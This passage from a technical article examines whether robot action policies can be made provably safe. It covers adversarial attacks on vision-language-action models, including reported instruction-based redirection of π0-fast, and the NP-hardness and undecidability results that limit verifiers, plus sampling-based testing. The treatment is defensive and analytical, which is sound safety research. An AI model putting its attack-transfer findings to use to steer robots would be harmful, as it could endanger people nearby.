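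They found that unfamiliar conditions can change a robot's movement substantially even when it succeeds. Two models with similar success rates under the same change could behave very differently. In one case, with a new camera angle, π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still completed the task.

A robot could plausibly move at its limits by accident, because clipping turns any large enough internal error into the most extreme permitted command. But Higham and colleagues' results don't show that this happens. Higher jerk can come from a small, abrupt correction, and the study leaves out failed attempts, which may include the most violent movements. The study was also entirely in simulation, where a collision can't damage the arm or injure anyone.

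### Is computation the obstacle?

Jiang and Haghtalab claim that computational difficulty rarely limits attackers, and the evidence from robots supports this claim for attacks that only need to disrupt a task. Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks developed on one group of simulated tasks on that group and three others. OpenVLA's success rate under attack was at most 10 per cent in every group. An attacker who can reuse such an input doesn't need to search for a new one for each task, and may not need the weights of the particular robot's policy if its developer started from a public model.

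For a chosen movement, the claim is true in a less useful sense. The GPT-2 search was quick because it could use any internal vectors, and more computing power wouldn't give an attacker that freedom on a robot. Someone who can alter only part of an image must also deal with real joint readings and a scene that changes as the arm moves. Any filter outside the network will also check the resulting command, whatever input produced it. Lack of access can limit even the redirection attacks, because their search runs the policy repeatedly in the same scene. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this access may overestimate what an attacker can do against a locked-down system.

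The difficulty of current attacks is a poor basis for a safety promise. In *AttackVLA*, π0-fast was the most robust of the three models, and attempts to make it hold a chosen action through its instruction never succeeded. Li, Zhao and colleagues attributed the differences in robustness to the way each model turns actions into tokens. Seven months later, Puthumanaillam and colleagues redirected π0-fast in 95.6 per cent of eligible episodes, also through its instruction. The goals were different, so the second result doesn't prove that the first attack could have worked, but it does show that the failure of one attack is weak evidence that another will fail. A success rate of 0 per cent can mean that no suitable instruction exists or that the search missed it, and more testing of the same kind can't distinguish between the two.

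## Can a verifier decide which actions a network can produce?

When an attack fails to find a harmful input, one may still exist, and a proof could settle the question. But if a policy is surjective, every forbidden action has an input that produces it, so the claim that no input produces a forbidden action is false and no verifier can prove it. The claim is also false for a policy that can produce every action except a set of volume zero, provided the forbidden actions have positive volume. In both cases, a verifier can at most prove that inputs from a restricted set don't produce forbidden actions.

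The policy

u = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

outputs 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative, so it covers all real numbers. An input of 1.4 gives the dangerous command of 2.8. If the sensor only delivers values between −0.1 and 0.1, however, u stays between −0.1 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic is enough to prove this. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.1, so u lies between 0 − 0.1 and 0.2 − 0.

A developer who wants a guarantee for all inputs first has to know whether the network is surjective. Whether a plain ReLU network is surjective depends on its weights.

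### A test that is easy to state

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single output, which they call two-layer networks because they count the output layer. If the units have no biases (added constants), the network is surjective exactly when some input gives a positive output and another gives a negative one. Multiplying the input by a positive number scales the output by the same factor, so one output of each sign is enough to produce all the others. In the example, an input of 1 gives 2, so an input of 1.4 gives 2.8.

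Biases don't affect whether the network is surjective. Adding a constant b inside a ReLU changes its output by at most |b|, so all the biases together change the network's output by a bounded amount. If the output is unbounded in both directions without biases, it is also unbounded in both directions with them, and because it is continuous, it takes every value in between. Without its bias, the policy ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) from an earlier section becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0. The original policy is therefore not surjective, which is consistent with its range of 0 to 1.

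It is easy to find one nonzero output, but harder to find an output of the opposite sign or prove that none exists. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding surjectivity is *NP-complete*. If a network is surjective, a suitable input lets anyone confirm it quickly, but no known method quickly decides the question for every network. Such a method would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

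### A graph problem inside a network

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a *cut* with positive weight. Each edge of the graph has an integer weight, which may be negative. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights of the edges between the groups.

Take a triangle with a weight of 2 between nodes 1 and 2, −3 between nodes 1 and 3, and −1 between nodes 2 and 3. The corresponding network has one input per node and two ReLUs per edge. Since ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|, it computes

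φ(x) = 2|x₁ − x₂| − 3|x₁ − x₃| − |x₂ − x₃|

Setting one node's input to 1 and the others to 0 gives the weight of the cut that separates that node from the others. The last column of the table shows the results when the weight between nodes 2 and 3 is −2 instead.

| Separated node | Input | Output | Output with −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −4 | −5 |

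The first network gives outputs of both signs, so it is surjective. For example, the input (0, 2.8, 0) gives 2.8. The second network never gives a positive output.

Checking the cuts is enough because every input is built from them. For example, raising nodes 2 and 3 together by 1 and then node 2 by another 2 gives (0, 3, 1). The first step uses the cut between node 1 and the other two nodes, which has weight −1. The second uses the cut that separates node 2, which has weight 1. The output is therefore 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1, which matches the formula's result, 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.

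A triangle has three cuts, but a graph with 50 nodes has about 560 trillion. A fast test for surjectivity would show whether any of these cuts is positive without checking each one.

### The same question as geometry

A *zonotope* is the shape obtained by adding line segments. The zonotope of a list of vectors contains every point obtained by multiplying each vector by a number from 0 to 1 and adding the results. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and including (1, 1) in the list gives a hexagon.

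In a network without biases, a unit ReLU(w · x) equals how far the segment from 0 to w extends in the direction of x, multiplied by the length of x. Adding units adds their segments, so the units with positive output weights form one zonotope, Z⁺, and those with negative output weights form another, Z⁻. The output is positive for some x exactly when Z⁺ extends farther than Z⁻ in some direction, that is, when Z⁺ doesn't lie inside Z⁻.

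For the policy 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), Z⁺ is the interval from 0 to 2 and Z⁻ is the interval from −1 to 0. Neither contains the other, so the policy gives outputs of both signs. By contrast, the network

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

has a square as Z⁺ and the square's diagonal as Z⁻. The square extends beyond the diagonal, and the input (1, −1) gives an output of 1. But the diagonal lies inside the square, so no input gives a negative output and the network isn't surjective.

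Once someone has found a negative output, deciding surjectivity is equivalent to deciding whether Z⁺ is not contained in Z⁻. Engineers already use zonotopes to enclose a robot's possible states, so progress on either problem would carry over to the other.

These results apply only to networks with a single output, and a robot arm usually needs seven. With more than one output, checking that each takes both signs is not enough, because a network that outputs (x, x) passes that check but covers only a line in the plane. Froese and colleagues leave open how to characterize surjectivity for two or more outputs, and they suspect that deciding it is even harder than for one.

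### Small input sets don't remove the difficulty

Asking whether a network ever gives a positive output is the reverse of a basic verification task, which is to prove that the output is at most zero for every input in a stated set. Froese and colleagues show that this task remains hard in the worst case for any input set that contains a ball, however small.

The triangle network shows why. Shrinking its input from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.001, 0) shrinks its output from 1 to 0.001, which is still positive. So a network like this with a positive output anywhere also has one in every ball around zero. Changing the biases moves this behaviour from zero to any other point.

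This result undermines the hope that a narrow operating domain will make verification easy in general. It matters less when the limit leaves a margin, because the hard cases are those in which the limit is very close to what the network can output. For example, if every input of the triangle network is within 0.001 of zero, the output can't exceed 0.004, so staying below an allowed maximum of 0.5 is easy to prove.

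### The cost of more inputs and more layers

Every ReLU network divides its input space into pieces on which it is linear. A verifier can list the pieces and solve a simple optimization problem on each. If the network has d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the number of pieces is at most roughly

n^(h × d)

Everett and colleagues analyzed a quadrotor controller with six inputs and two layers of 32 units. The formula gives about 10¹⁸ pieces for this network, but their software never listed them because it only computed bounds.

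In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an exact method could avoid this growth when the network has few inputs. An exact method can do so for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective. For a layer with d inputs, the running time is at most about (d + 1)^d times a fixed power of the layer's size. With three inputs, the first factor is 64, regardless of how many units the layer has.

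Surjectivity and verification have no such shortcut if the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* holds. This is the widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the number of its variables. Under this assumption, the number of inputs has to stay in the exponent of the running time, so listing the pieces is essentially the best possible exact method. A first version of the work appeared at ICLR in 2026, and the extended version of September 2026 adds that depth causes the same growth even when the number of inputs is fixed.

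The proof for one hidden layer uses networks whose maximum output depends on whether a graph contains a set of mutually linked nodes. For a graph with three groups of 1,000 nodes each, the network has one input per group, and certain whole-number inputs stand for the nodes. The output gains at most one point for each input that matches a node and at most one for each pair of inputs whose nodes are linked. Its maximum is 6 if the graph contains three mutually linked nodes, one from each group, and at most 5 otherwise. Trying every choice of one node per group takes a billion evaluations, and each further group of 1,000 nodes adds one input and multiplies the number of evaluations by 1,000.

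With a single input, surjectivity is easy to decide at any depth. A verifier can remove the biases and check whether the outputs at 1 and −1 have opposite signs. With two inputs and no limit on depth, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard. Even approximating a network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

These are worst-case results about specially constructed networks. A trained policy may be much easier to analyze, and verifiers already handle many trained networks with an enormous number of pieces. But the results make it very unlikely that anyone will find a verifier that is both exact and fast for every network.

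### Why transformers are an easy case

Deciding whether a plain ReLU network is surjective seems hard, and the answer depends on the weights, so a verifier has to examine them. This is compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's proof that whole families of transformers are surjective, because the proof concerns different networks. A stack of layers with pre-layer normalization and residual connections is surjective for every setting of the weights, so a verifier can correctly answer "yes" without examining them.

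Verification becomes hard again when the inputs are restricted. For example, whether a layer's output x + r(x) stays below 1.5 for all x between −1 and 1 depends on how large the computed part r gets in that interval, and r may be a complicated network. The hardness proofs don't cover transformers directly, but transformers contain MLPs with similar nonlinear steps, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to verify.

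An encoder or an action head can also make surjectivity depend on the weights again, as the section on real policies explained. It may therefore be hard to decide even whether a complete policy is surjective.

### When the robot can run forever

A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann consider a ReLU network that controls a system in discrete steps. Given a set of starting states and a set of target states, both described by linear inequalities, they ask whether the system reaches a target state from some starting state in any number of steps. They prove that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even with unlimited time.

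The result holds even when the controlled system simply takes the network's output as its next state. The construction uses a single starting state and a network with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. One hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

The proof turns the network into a computer. The three numbers in the state are the current line of a program and the values of two counters. Each line of the program raises a counter by 1, lowers it by 1, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. One pass through the network carries out one line. To test whether the line number p is 5, for instance, a network can compute

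ReLU(ReLU(p − 4) − 2·ReLU(p − 5))

which is 1 when p is 5 and 0 for every other whole number.

Consider a program with three lines:

- Line 0 raises the first counter.
- Line 1 jumps to line 0 if the second counter is zero.
- Line 2 stops.

The states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. The second counter never changes, so the program never reaches line 2. Simulating the program would not prove this, because the simulation would run forever. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they stop. So no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether the state "line 2" is reachable.

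Part of the question can be answered if the controlled system is simple enough. Schilling and Zimmermann require that automata (machines with finitely many internal states) can check the system's behaviour by reading the endless binary digits of the numbers involved. Systems that switch between finitely many linear rules of motion meet this condition. The problem is then *semi-decidable*. A procedure checks whether an unsafe state is reachable in zero steps, then one, then two, and so on. If an unsafe state is reachable, the procedure eventually detects this, but otherwise it may never finish.

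This result has limited practical importance for robots. The proof needs exact numbers that can grow without limit, while a robot's joints have end stops and its computer stores finitely many digits. Most safety claims also cover a fixed period, and for a fixed number of steps the same procedure gives a definite answer. Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular robots either. For example, one line of algebra shows that a robot that halves its distance from zero at every step will never leave the interval from −1 to 1.

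### What current tools can verify

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers each year on claims about a single pass through a network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams and 25 groups of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

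A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so one mistake cancels 15 successes. The best tool on each group of problems receives 100 points regardless of how many it solves, so the final scores rank the tools but don't measure the share of problems each one solves.

One group of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these problems vary a single pixel, and others vary all 150,528 numbers in the image, as many as OpenVLA receives. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends on more than its size. If only one pixel varies, most ReLUs probably stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so the verifier has few to split into cases.

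Transformers in the competition are far smaller. The two vision transformers have two and three layers, and they classify about 60 per cent of small test images correctly. The claims allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. After training, batch normalization only multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers, so it doesn't keep large inputs within a bound. The tested networks therefore lack the layer normalization that Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem relies on.

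Another group of problems, closer to robotics, joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the image.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof may not hold for the running software. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues now check each counterexample in one fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that a case extremely close to the limit could still give a different result in another environment. A robot developer should therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than the one the robot needs.

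### Verifying a controller in motion

A separate competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems covers networks in a control loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 groups of problems, including cars, pendulums and aircraft. The tool CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries to prove the claim.

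CORA settled 21 of 23 cases, with 14 proofs and 7 violations, but its developers tuned the settings for each group of problems. They also proved one claim, about balancing a pole on a cart, only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which left about 2.6 per cent of the original set by volume.

The hardest robot-like machine to be verified was a quadrotor with 12 state variables. CORA took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of its flight. CORA couldn't settle a spacecraft docking problem because its computed set of possible states grew too large, although the simulated runs looked stable.

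The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a small robot that steers round an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size that was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This is encouraging for developers who can choose how to train a policy, though each network had only two hidden layers of 64 units.

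The table compares these networks with two policies from earlier sections. The weights of the first two follow from their layer sizes.

| Network | Task | Approximate number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARCH quadrotor controller | Hold a height | 9,000 |
| ARCH docking controller | Approach a spacecraft | 68,000 |
| Digit's transformer | Walk | 1.4 million |
| VGG-16 | Classify images | 138 million |
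| OpenVLA | Follow instructions with an arm | 7 billion |

OpenVLA has about 50 times as many weights as VGG-16 and 100,000 times as many as the docking controller. The difference in difficulty is larger than these ratios suggest, because verifying VGG-16 involves classifying one image, while verifying a claim about a robot requires tracking the effects of hundreds of actions. Full verification of a current VLA in a realistic scene is well beyond what these results demonstrate.

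### What sampling can guarantee

For a policy of that size, a developer can instead run the robot many times and count failures. This can't guarantee how the policy behaves on every input, so the hardness results no longer apply. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 per cent, 300 runs without a failure would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. A developer who observes 300 such runs can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is close to 6 per cent for 50 runs.

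Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At a minute per run, that is almost six years of continuous operation. Simulation is faster, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator, not the robot. It also matters whether the failure rate is per run or per action, because a policy that acts 50 times a second and fails once in a million actions fails about every five and a half hours.

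*Conformal prediction* uses a set of test runs to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a developer records the highest joint speed in each of 99 runs. If the next run comes from the same conditions, all 100 runs are equally likely to contain the highest speed, so the chance that the new run exceeds the previous maximum is at most 1 per cent. The method requires no knowledge of the network. But the 1 per cent figure is an average over all runs and all possible test sets, so it may not hold in a particular situation. If a child stands near the bench in 1 per cent of runs, and the robot moves too fast in all of those runs and in no others, the overall rate is still 1 per cent.

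Both methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. A new camera, a different workplace or further training can break this assumption, and an attacker breaks it deliberately.
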